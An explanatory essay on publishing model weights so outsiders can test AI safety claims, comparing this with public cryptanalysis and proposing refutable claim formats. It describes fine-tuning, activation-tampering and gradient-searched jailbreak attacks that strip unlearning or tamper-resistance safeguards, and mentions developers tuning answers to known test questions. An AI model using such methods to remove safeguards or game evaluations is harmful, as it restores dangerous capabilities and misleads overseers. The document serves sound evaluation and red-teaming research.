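# Releasing Model Weights So That Outsiders Can Test Safety Claims

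## What a released checkpoint adds to a safety claim

Some developers of AI language models claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that nobody can cheaply remove its safeguards, and then publish the model so that other people can check. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made such a claim for TAR, a safeguard meant to prevent an attacker from restoring a model's knowledge of weapons-related biology by retraining it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, downloaded the protected model and reran three of the original attacks five times each, with different random seeds. In its most successful run, each attack raised the model's score on a multiple-choice biosecurity test from about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, to more than 60%, close to the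 score of the same model without TAR.

Public weights made this outside test possible, that is, a test by people who neither built the technique nor report to those who did.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, measures the error, and uses the gradient to shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each round of adjustment is called a step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a small collection of texts about one subject. A prompt, the text a user sends to the model, affects the answer but doesn't change the weights.

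Most people use language models through hosted services, where the company keeps the weights and the user sends prompts and receives answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access and compares it with white-box access, where a tester has the weights. A white-box tester can fine-tune the model to see whether missing knowledge returns. The tester can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and check them for traces of a subject that the model's answers show no knowledge of. The tester can alter the activations while the model runs, and can use a program that searches for harmful prompts by calculating with the model's gradients, whereas a black-box tester has to guess.

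A tester who has the weights can also repeat an attack as often as the computing budget allows. A hosting company can monitor its users, filter their requests and close their accounts, but Qi and colleagues point out that these controls do not apply once the weights are open.

Other teams can then repeat the test exactly, because everyone has the same file. When Qi and colleagues examined RepNoise, another safeguard against retraining, they first reproduced the published results using the developers' checkpoint and code. They then enabled random shuffling of the attack's training data, which the original code had disabled. At two of the attack settings, the worst result over five runs was almost as bad as for the unprotected model. Without a shared checkpoint, the two teams could have disagreed about whether they had tested the same model.

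Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much access to a model's weights matters in testing. They used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked each resulting version with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations instead of its prompt. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly, and a version treated with one method, representation rerouting, answered 26%. The best prompt attack raised that figure only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The gap varied a good deal between methods. For the TAR models, the best prompt attack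 reached 29% and the best tampering attack reached 36%, though their text was often not fluent. The experiment covered one fairly small model and one subject.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers make a model unlearn a subject by training it further to remove or suppress what it knows about that subject. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines success as a model that neither exhibits nor retains the knowledge and performs the same as before on everything else. Much of the difficulty is that a model can stop exhibiting knowledge that its weights still hold, which is called suppression. A little further training can then bring the knowledge back, which researchers call relearning. Even after perfect removal, the paper adds, a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts that the developer left in place.

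In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the chosen subject before training so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this claim in *Deep Ignorance* for models they trained from scratch, and they also released a matched baseline trained in the same way on unfiltered data. If the claim holds, an attacker has to teach the model the subject because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. The claim covers only what the weights contain. They also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

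For both kinds of claim, developers usually measure proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless expert knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. They commonly use the biology section of WMDP, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and the percentages above come from it.

A claim of tamper resistance is a claim about how much retraining or other interference a safeguard survives, whether that safeguard is unlearning or a trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that anyone could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless. Such a claim therefore needs measurements of both what the attacker recovers and what ordinary users lose. In the biosecurity experiments, TAR cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

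A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A developer can claim jailbreak resistance for a model whose weights it never releases. One technique behind such claims is circuit breaking, the general name for the rerouting method that Che and colleagues tested. It trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, which should disrupt the model's processing of that text.

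Access to weights helps outsiders test claims about prompts because it allows gradient searches, which find prompts that look like gibberish and that no human tester would think to write. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by searching on an open model and happened to work on the closed ones too. In unlearning experiments, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks and generally recovered more of the unlearned knowledge. This evidence suggests that a tampering test gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve, even if the developer never releases the model's weights.

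### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Nobody can test these claims until the developer provides a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can access, do and spend. The attack budget is the limit on steps, data, computation or money within which the claim should hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a defence is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker with unlimited money, who could always train a new model on the forbidden subject. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget, while Qi and colleagues, who worked from an earlier version of their paper, quote a claim of up to 5,000 steps.

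Makers of safes have long specified the kind of attack a safe should withstand. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A break-in that takes an hour does not refute the rating. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful research but does not break the defence.

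The attacker should try hard within the threat model, which means using an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence. Standard attacks with default settings are a poor substitute because their inventors tuned them on older defences, and they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to how robust it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks on thirteen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a system err. The researchers read the paper on each defence for reasons it might fail, studied its source code for more, and then built an attack around what they found.

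### Release as a credibility device

A credibility device is an action that is worse for the claimant if the claim is false than if it is true, so taking it gives others some reason to believe the claim. Publishing weights can work this way. The developer gives critics what they need to refute the claim, cannot recall the copies, and is embarrassed if the claim fails. A developer who expects the claim to fail therefore has a reason not to release the weights.

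Releasing weights is evidence for a safety claim only if the developer stands to lose more by releasing them when the claim is false. The expense of giving competitors a free model is the same whether or not the safeguard holds, so an observer can't learn anything about the safeguard from it. Suppose an observer starts at even odds and thinks that developers with sound claims release their weights in 60% of cases and developers with unsound claims in 20%. A release should then move the observer to odds of three to one (60 divided by 20) that the claim is sound. If developers with unsound claims expected nobody to test the weights, they would release them about as often as the others, and the odds would hardly move.

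These odds depend on what developers believe, and developers can be sincerely wrong. Carlini and colleagues warn that after long work on a defence it is easy to assume it holds, especially when the first attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 different attacks on their own models. A release is therefore evidence of the developer's confidence, but evidence about the safeguard itself has to come from outsiders' later findings. A refusal to release doesn't prove much either, since developers have security and commercial reasons to withhold weights whether or not a claim is true.

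Release adds credibility under three conditions. The first is that the released model must be the one the claim is about. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to publish the exact model they evaluated, because otherwise comparisons with the paper are unreliable. A mismatch can occur without bad faith. The TAR team replaced its biosecurity checkpoint with a second version after finding a fault in the training data. Qi and colleagues had already tested the first version, so they had to keep the results for the two versions separate.

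Capable people must also try to break the model. A download count does not measure this, since most people who download a model want to use it. Shared tools make testing less work. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. But a standard suite cannot replace an attack designed for one defence, and testers can all overlook the same weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises recent work for concentrating on retraining, when a person who runs a private copy can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

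Finally, failures must be made public, as TAR's were. The International Conference on Learning Representations published both the defence by Tamirisa and colleagues and the test by Qi and colleagues in 2025, so a reader who finds the claim can find the refutation in the same proceedings. If nobody publishes anything after a release, an observer cannot tell whether attackers failed or never tried.

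### Code, audits and hosted demonstrations

A developer can also invite scrutiny by publishing the code and keeping the weights. Code is the fullest description of a method, but a critic must still retrain the model, which takes time and money. For *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an earlier study of defences against adversarial examples, the researchers had complete source code for only four of the defences. Carlini and colleagues report that these researchers spent five times longer rebuilding defences than testing them. If a rebuilt model then fails, the developer can blame the rebuilding. Che and colleagues partly answered that objection by testing the developers' public checkpoint as well as TAR models they had trained themselves. Testing data filtering without the weights would cost far more, because a critic would have to repeat the whole training run,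 which for O'Brien and colleagues meant 550 billion tokens (word fragments) for each model.

A hired auditor can examine more than a public release allows. Casper and colleagues describe auditors who work at the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets them run any test without copying the weights. These auditors may also see training data and internal test results, which a release of weights leaves out. Such an audit may be the best option for a model too dangerous to publish. But the developer who pays for it usually chooses the auditor, the scope and the time allowed, and may control what is published, and a reader who distrusts the audit cannot repeat it. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the practice in January 2024, developers did most evaluation of private models themselves and disclosed the results selectively. The voluntary outside audits on public record had mainly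 studied inputs and outputs.

A hosted demonstration lets anyone try to break a model through a web page or a programming interface. Many more people can take part than in an audit, but they can only use prompts unless the host also offers fine-tuning. Users often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The case for hosted testing is that it examines the system people use, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit for roughly this reason. Hosted testing suits claims about a whole service, including its filters, but testing claims about what the weights contain or how they respond to retraining requires access to the weights.

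## Why cryptographers publish their designs, and how far models are alike

Cryptographers have invited strangers to attack their work for much longer than AI developers have. A cipher is a method of turning a message into text that outsiders cannot read. The sender and receiver share a secret key, often a word or a long number, that lets the receiver recover the message. Modern cryptographers usually publish the whole cipher and keep only the key secret.

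### The enemy knows the system

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, an essay for a French military journal. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key. He reasoned that an army that wants many officers to use a cipher has to give them all the equipment, and it may lose a copy in any battle.

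His third requirement is that the correspondents can change the key whenever they like, so an army that loses a key can pick a new one and keep its system. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint of the English translation, remark that people often forget this clause.

The principle requires only that a cipher stay safe if the enemy learns how it works, so a designer could satisfy it without publishing anything. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He argued that officers who had never learned to break ciphers would keep making the blunders that give keys away. The ministry itself had been overconfident. During the Russo-Turkish war, it received an enciphered dispatch on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers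 was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and he succeeded within hours.

In 1949, the American mathematician Claude Shannon built a mathematical theory on the same assumption. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each possible key. Shannon assumes the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He calls this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also considers it realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

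### Why a cipher has to survive public attack

Shannon's analysis of a simple cipher shows why designers find it hard to judge their own work. The cipher replaces each letter with another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. A machine that tried a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. But some letters are far more common than others in English, and the cipher preserves that pattern. Counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message cuts the number of plausible keys to about 10¹⁴, and similar checks soon identify the right one. The large number of keys protects the message only if no such shortcut exists.

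A designer can check a cipher against every published shortcut and still miss one. Shannon observes that many systems built to resist all known methods of attack led people to develop new methods, which then broke them. Because nobody can check a cipher against attacks that haven't been thought of yet, cryptographers rely on a record of capable people trying and failing to break it. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) compares someone who chooses an untested cipher to a doctor who prescribes tortilla-chip powder, because it might work, instead of a well-studied antibiotic.

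A secret design never builds up that record. In an earlier issue of *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) listed six systems that researchers broke within months of learning how they worked, including the cipher on DVDs. Some had been widely used for years. He attributed the delay to tedium, because most academic cryptographers lack the skill or patience to reconstruct a hidden algorithm from a product. Military codebreakers do not share that reluctance, so secrecy had deterred the people who would have reported the flaws but not the most dangerous attackers.

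Secrecy can also be hard to combine with wide use. The US National Security Agency kept its cipher Skipjack classified until June 1998. According to *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1998), the agency released the design because it wanted a software version of its encryption product Fortezza and could get one no other way.

### AES and the post-quantum process

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers worldwide to propose a replacement for DES, the country's ageing encryption standard. Fifteen candidates for the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) were public by August 1998, and the entrants and other researchers spent the next two years attacking them. NIST cut the list to five in August 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published the standard in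 November 2001. More than two decades later, nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

NIST's next large process went less smoothly. A big enough quantum computer could break the methods that computers now use to agree on keys over a public network, so in December 2016 NIST called for replacements. According to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025), submissions closed in November 2017, and NIST announced its first choices in July 2022 after three rounds of public review. It kept four other candidates under study, including SIKE.

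SIKE grew out of a 2011 protocol called SIDH. Each party computes a secret map from one elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) to another, and sends the second curve to the other party. Each also reveals where its map moves certain points, because otherwise the two parties could not arrive at the same key. According to Castryck and Decru's (2023) slides for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, earlier analysts had found attacks on unusual variants, but the best general attack on an ordinary computer took a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of a large prime. For SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, that is roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far beyond any computer.

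SIKE advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru submitted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) to a public archive of cryptology papers. Their attack recovers the secret key from the extra points that the parties exchange, using a criterion from pure mathematics due to Ernst Kani. In the final version of the paper, they report breaking SIKEp434 in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

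The larger versions offered little more protection. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a talk two days after the paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) put the time to break the largest at about 20 hours. The same code solved a reduced version, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes. The SIKE team now acknowledges on NIST's candidates page that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and that nobody should use them.

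The process worked in that SIKE was broken before it became a standard. But the break came eleven years after the protocol appeared and after three rounds of official review, so long public study had made a fatal flaw less likely without ruling one out. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST had prepared for that possibility by picking fourth-round candidates whose security rested on different mathematical assumptions from its main choice, so that a single discovery would not leave it without a secure option. In March 2025 it selected one of the three unbroken candidates, HQC, as an additional standard.

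### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Companies sometimes offer money to anyone who can break their product and cite the unclaimed prize as proof that the product is secure. Schneier's 1998 newsletter gives three reasons to reject that inference.

A real attacker may know everything except the key, and cryptographers count any weakness as a result, even if it only allows an attack too slow to use in practice. A typical contest, by contrast, supplies some encrypted text, hides the method and pays only for recovering the original message. The designers of a cipher called FEAL ran such a contest in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, yet cryptographers have broken FEAL repeatedly by several methods.

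His next premise is that nobody controls or measures the analysis in a contest. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may have done 1,000 hours of useful work, or they may all have tried the same things. They may not even be competent. If no one claims the money, the sponsor can't tell which of these is true.

Finally, Schneier argues that prizes attract few experts. At $125 an hour, which he called a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, not enough time even to get into the code. A prize of $100,000 would not pay for a thorough job either. He thought a contest became interesting at a million dollars, which few companies could afford. An expert might also find nothing, lose to a faster rival or have a sponsor who refuses to pay. It is safer to do paid consulting, or to attack a system that people would want to read a paper about.

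The premises about rules and money describe badly designed contests, and Schneier accepted that better ones exist. He approved of the AES process and of the challenges run by the company RSA, which set problems that researchers already wanted to solve. He also defended his own team's offer of $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, its AES candidate. He had an obvious interest in defending that offer, but his conditions are easy to check: the team had published the complete design, anyone could use it freely, and no rule restricted what counted as a result. The premise about unmeasured effort applies even to a fair contest, including one on an AI model, unless the organisers record what the entrants tried. These objections don't apply when someone wins the prize, since a working attack is evidence whatever the rules were.

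### What carries over to AI safeguards

Designers in both fields overrate their own work for much the same reason. They test it against the attacks they can think of, which they have already designed it to stop. Kerckhoffs quotes a French general who said that ciphers with a changing alphabet were unreadable, or nearly so, and then presents a new way to break the most common ones. TAR's developers attacked their own models many times, but outsiders later defeated the safeguard. Earlier machine-learning defences had often failed in similar ways.

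Hidden designs escape scrutiny in both fields, but the case for openness is arguably stronger for models. A cryptographer with enough time can often extract a secret cipher from a chip or program, while no amount of prompting will ordinarily reveal a hosted model's weights.

### Where the comparison strains

Kerckhoffs could let the enemy have the system because the key stayed secret. A released model has no such key, since the honest user and the attacker have the same weights. Shannon concluded that a cipher with only one possible key has no secrecy at all, because the intended reader and the enemy have the same information.

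Cryptographers do, however, trust some public objects that have no key. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint, but if the function is good, nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable file from it. The only protection is the work needed to reverse the function, and a claim that a model resists tampering is likewise a claim about how much work an attacker would need. Shannon measured such protection in hours of work, and thought a cipher good enough if it delayed the enemy until the information was out of date. That standard suits battlefield orders better than knowledge of how to make a weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades. The lack of a key matters less for data filtering, which is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, leaving nothing for a key to protect.

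A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them, even if the safeguard is broken. An army can change a compromised key, and NIST could drop SIKE and standardise something else, but old copies of a model keep working after the developer publishes a better one. Cryptography has a similar problem, since an enemy who stored encrypted messages years ago can read them once someone breaks the cipher. Cryptographers therefore analyse a system publicly before anyone relies on it. A developer can do the same by applying the safeguard to a weak model, releasing that model, and waiting for attacks before using the method on anything stronger.

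Safeguards also lack an agreed security margin. The version of Rijndael with the shortest key scrambles its input in ten rounds. When NIST chose Rijndael, the best published attacks on that version reached only six or seven rounds, leaving a known margin of three or four. Shannon described another way to gain confidence in a cipher, which is to show that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. No one has shown that removing a safeguard from a language model requires solving such a problem. Success is also harder to define for attacks on safeguards. A codebreaker who finds the right key sees readable text, but two experts could reasonably differ over how to describe what an attacker has achieved by raising a model's test score from 25% to 45%.

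One defence of safeguards is that cryptography's guarantees are less solid than they can sound. Alagic and colleagues write only of the "presumed hardness" of the problems behind NIST's main post-quantum choice, and AES has no reduction to a famous hard problem. AES's reputation comes from its design and from years of failed attacks, which a safeguard could in principle accumulate too. Developers could also measure a rough margin by publishing how much knowledge returns as the attacker uses more steps and data. But such a measurement covers only the attacks that someone has run, and it can't produce a figure like the trillions of years of guessing that Shannon could calculate from the number of keys, so this difficulty has the weakest answer of the four.

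The last difference is that the object under attack may itself be dangerous. A candidate cipher protects no one's messages while researchers study it, so breaking it exposes none. If testers strip the safeguard from a capable model, they create a model that can do the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent, and anyone who repeats their work can have one too. Publishing attacks also carried some risk in Kerckhoffs's day, since he exposed weaknesses in ciphers that his own army was using. He argued that the country's enemies might otherwise exploit them first. That defence works when the army can replace its ciphers after the warning, but a developer cannot replace the safeguards in copies of a model it has already released.

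Using a weak model also helps, especially if testers measure only proxy knowledge. Cryptographers have long practised on reduced versions, such as ciphers with fewer rounds or the small SIKE instance that Microsoft set as a challenge, and they usually understand how much harder the full version should be to break. AI researchers have no comparable rule for how a safeguard's resistance changes with model size. Breaking a safeguard on a small model is a good reason to distrust the method, but a safeguard that survives there might still fail on a more capable model, which could relearn the subject faster or work out the missing parts for itself.

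## Stating a claim that outsiders can refute

Suppose a developer publishes a model and announces that it has forgotten biology hazards. One critic gets the model to name the bacterium that causes anthrax, and the developer objects that this is in any encyclopedia. Another retrains the model for a month until it answers much harder questions, and the developer objects that the announcement didn't cover retraining. Both objections are reasonable, because the announcement was too vague for any experiment to refute.

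### From a vague claim to a testable one

The developer can first name the behaviour by claiming that the model does not correctly answer expert questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The anthrax example no longer counts against the claim, but nobody can tell how many correct answers would refute it. The next version adds a measure and a failure threshold: "The model answers at most 35% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly." Since guessing scores about 25%, a model that scores 35% does as well as one that knows about 13% of the answers and guesses the rest. A critic can refute this version by running the test in the usual way and getting 40%.

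If a claim doesn't cover unusual prompts, a critic who needs one to reach 40% has not refuted it. To cover them, the developer has to state what access the attacker has. "No prompt raises the score above 35%" is almost certainly false, because a user can paste the answers into the prompt. A better version is "No prompt that an attacker finds within 2,500 steps of automated search raises the score above 35%, unless the prompt supplies the answers." In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran a search of that length, which took over seven hours on one processor, and could not get a treated model to answer either of two sample questions. A single prompt that meets the claim's conditions and raises the score on the full set of questions above 35% would refute the claim.

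If the developer publishes the weights, the claim also needs to state how much retraining it covers: "The score stays at or below 35% after up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of biology papers." O'Brien and colleagues reported these limits for their filtered models. A copy that scores 40% after 2,000 steps would refute the claim, but a copy that takes 50,000 steps to exceed 35% would not.

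A broken model could satisfy every version of the claim so far, so the developer adds, "Before any attack, the model answers at least 70% of the questions in MMLU correctly." MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. Anyone can refute this part of the claim without attacking the model.

### The claim as a formula

The finished claim has a compact form:

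For every attack *a* in *A* with cost(*a*) ≤ *B*: *H*(*a*(*M*)) ≤ *t*, and *U*(*M*) ≥ *u*.

- *M* is the released model, and *a*(*M*) is the same model under attack *a*, either with new weights or with the attacker's prompt.
- *A* is the class of attacks that the attacker's access allows. It includes doing nothing, so the ordinary test score has to pass too.
- cost(*a*) is what the attack uses up, and *B* is the attack budget.
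- *H* is the harm score, which measures the unwanted behaviour. Here it is the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions.
- *t* is the failure threshold, 35% in the example.
- *U* is the usefulness score of the untouched model, and *u* is the lowest value the developer promises.

Tamirisa and colleagues similarly call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model's safety score after an attack is "high across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks". This definition is good enough for comparing methods, but a critic can't refute a claim based on it by breaking the safeguard once, because the developer can answer that the safeguard still survives a broad range of attacks.

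Because the claim is worded "for every", one successful attack within the budget refutes it. No number of failed attacks can prove it, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that tests like theirs can only give a lower bound on the worst case. They plot the average of four fine-tuning runs, but an attacker would keep the most successful one. Testers of a "for every" claim should therefore report the worst result and, if the attacker needed five attempts to get it, count all five toward the budget.

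The unit used to measure an attack also needs care, because training steps vary in size. In the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered up to 32,768 tokens (16 passages of 2,048). In *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a framework for measuring tamper resistance, a step covered half as much. So two claims of resistance to 500 steps could involve quite different amounts of training.

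Attackers can also easily run more steps. The full attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training text to be the real obstacle, and estimate that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their own attack used excellent text, from a collection that included the papers behind the test questions. An attacker with worse text might need many more steps, though nobody knows how many. A budget should therefore specify the kind and amount of text as well as the number of steps.

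### Four strengths of claim

Developers make four claims about dangerous knowledge. The weakest, "does not answer", covers only the ordinary test, which a model can pass because it refuses, because its knowledge is suppressed or because it lacks the knowledge. "Cannot be prompted to answer" extends the claim to a stated class of prompts. "Cannot easily be retrained to answer" covers changes to the weights within a budget. "Never learned" concerns the model's history.

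Evidence for one of these claims may be of little use in judging another. Li and colleagues offered evidence that prompts could not recover what their unlearning method, RMU, had suppressed. They left retraining out of their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps the weights can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model. When they retrained a treated model on texts about computer security, its performance on that subject recovered. That result counts against any claim that the model resists retraining, but not against their claim about prompts.

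Tamirisa and colleagues, by contrast, excluded prompt attacks from their threat model. A claim that a model resists retraining therefore covers prompt attacks only if the developer puts both in *A*. The developer should also say whether an attacker may combine them. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences survived an attack that first retrained the model and then supplied a relevant passage in the prompt.

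The formula describes only scores, so it cannot express the claim that a model never learned a subject. A critic could challenge that claim by finding documents on the subject in the training data, although a model may learn little from a few documents. A critic could also retrain the model on text that doesn't teach the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with general Wikipedia text. Models treated with circuit breaking soon regained their biology scores, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

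A developer who claims both that a model never learned a subject and that it resists retraining needs separate evidence for each claim. A model that never learned the subject may still be easy to teach if the attacker has good texts, and a safeguard that only suppresses knowledge could in principle withstand a great deal of retraining.

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about computer security and 408 about chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues say the set cost over $200,000 to develop.

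Li and colleagues chose to test proxy knowledge because a public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself help attackers. The questions cover subjects that come before, lie close to or form part of the dangerous ones. For example, questions about published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible stand in for knowledge of how to develop new viruses. The researchers removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls.

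Li and colleagues used 122 of the removed biology questions to check the proxy. They gave these questions to one model before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public set. This supports the use of WMDP, but the check covered only one model and one unlearning method, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the questions are private.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. A low score is misleading if the model has this knowledge but suppresses it.

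WMDP is still used for this purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP and usefulness by accuracy on MMLU. A developer should name the version of the test as well, because the number of questions has changed. The Center for AI Safety's first announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, puts the number at 4,157, about 500 more than the final paper.

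### When a score does not mean knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, about the same as knowing 28% of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that did this would exceed the 35% threshold in the example even if it had never learned any biology. An attacker could also raise the score by training the model to take multiple-choice tests better, and a tester might mistake the increase for relearning.

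Their first of two repairs was to remove questions that language models could answer from the options alone. They showed three other models the options without the questions, and one still picked the right option 55% of the time. Removing the questions that these models could answer this way left 868 of the 1,273.

The second repair removes the options from the prompt, leaving only the question. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrected for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

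The question format can decide whether a model passes. One of the filtered models scored 35.4% on the 868-question subset, just over the example threshold, but 24.4% in the completion format, about what guessing would produce. Shortcuts that the three models missed might explain the higher score. But the completion format is harder, and the matched baseline scored only 36.3% in it. A model may pick a right answer that it would not rate as probable on its own. Reporting both scores gives critics less reason to suspect that the developer chose the format that suited its claim.

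Fewer questions also make a score less precise. On 1,273 questions, a model that guesses will usually score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25%. On 100 questions, the number Dahlgren and Muhamed used to save computing time, the margin is about 8.5 points, so a guessing model would often score above a 30% threshold and fail.

### The usefulness floor

Dahlgren and Muhamed's results show why a harm score needs a usefulness score beside it. They retrained eleven models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. The safety score was the share of biology questions a model got wrong, and the capability score was its average accuracy on three general tests. Over the whole attack, a Llama 3 model protected by TAR scored 0.917 for safety. A model guessing at random would score about 0.75, so the protected model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its capability score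 was 0.144, and it came last in the overall ranking. These figures describe the model during an attack, so they are compatible with the smaller capability loss that Tamirisa and colleagues measured before any attack.

The overall ranking multiplies safety by capability at each point in the attack, so a model cannot do well by being safe at one time and useful at another. But a single score still lets one quality make up for the other. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini ranked first, with no added defence against tampering. With separate limits on harm and usefulness, a developer can't make up for a dangerous model by making it more capable.

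An average score can also hide damage to subjects close to the forbidden one. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to one model, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and its computer security score from 65% to 45%. Whether the virology loss counts as damage depends on what the developer meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their usefulness measure because it overlaps with WMDP, but they reported school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects unrelated to biology. A developer can avoid the dispute by setting a minimum score for each neighbouring subject the model is supposed to keep.

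The claim should also set a minimum usability for the attacked model. An attack could damage a model so badly that it always chose the longest option on a multiple-choice biology test, which would raise its score to 46% even though it could no longer explain anything. To exclude such cases, the developer can count an attack only if *V*(*a*(*M*)) ≥ *v*, where *V* measures how usable the attacked model is and *v* is the minimum.

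*V* should measure whether the attacked model can still write fluently and reason about the forbidden subject, which is fairer than reusing the general test for *U*. An attacker who wants help with biology may not care that the model has forgotten law and history. If *v* required the attacked model to keep its full MMLU score, the developer could dismiss a real break because of losses the attacker would accept.

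## Choosing what to publish with the claim

Once the claim is precise, the developer has to decide which files to publish with it. The obvious one is the treated model, to which the developer applied the safety technique. A critic who has only that file may break the safeguard and still be unable to explain why it failed or how much effect it ever had.

### What each part of a release allows

Outsiders can use the treated checkpoint to attack the exact model that the claim describes, and the model before treatment to measure what the treatment changed. If the treated model scores 26% on biology, the treatment had a large effect if the score was 70% before, but very little effect if it was 30%.

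A model can also change simply because someone trained it further. *TamperBench* reports this problem with CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data. Applying CTRL to a Llama model sharply lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but so did training the model on the same kind of data without the rewriting. The researchers therefore could not blame CTRL for the drop. To help outsiders separate these effects, a developer should also publish a matched baseline, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

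Publishing an untreated model is harmless if it was already public, as Llama was. But if the model is new and dangerous, publishing the untreated version gives attackers the capabilities that the safeguard is meant to keep from them.

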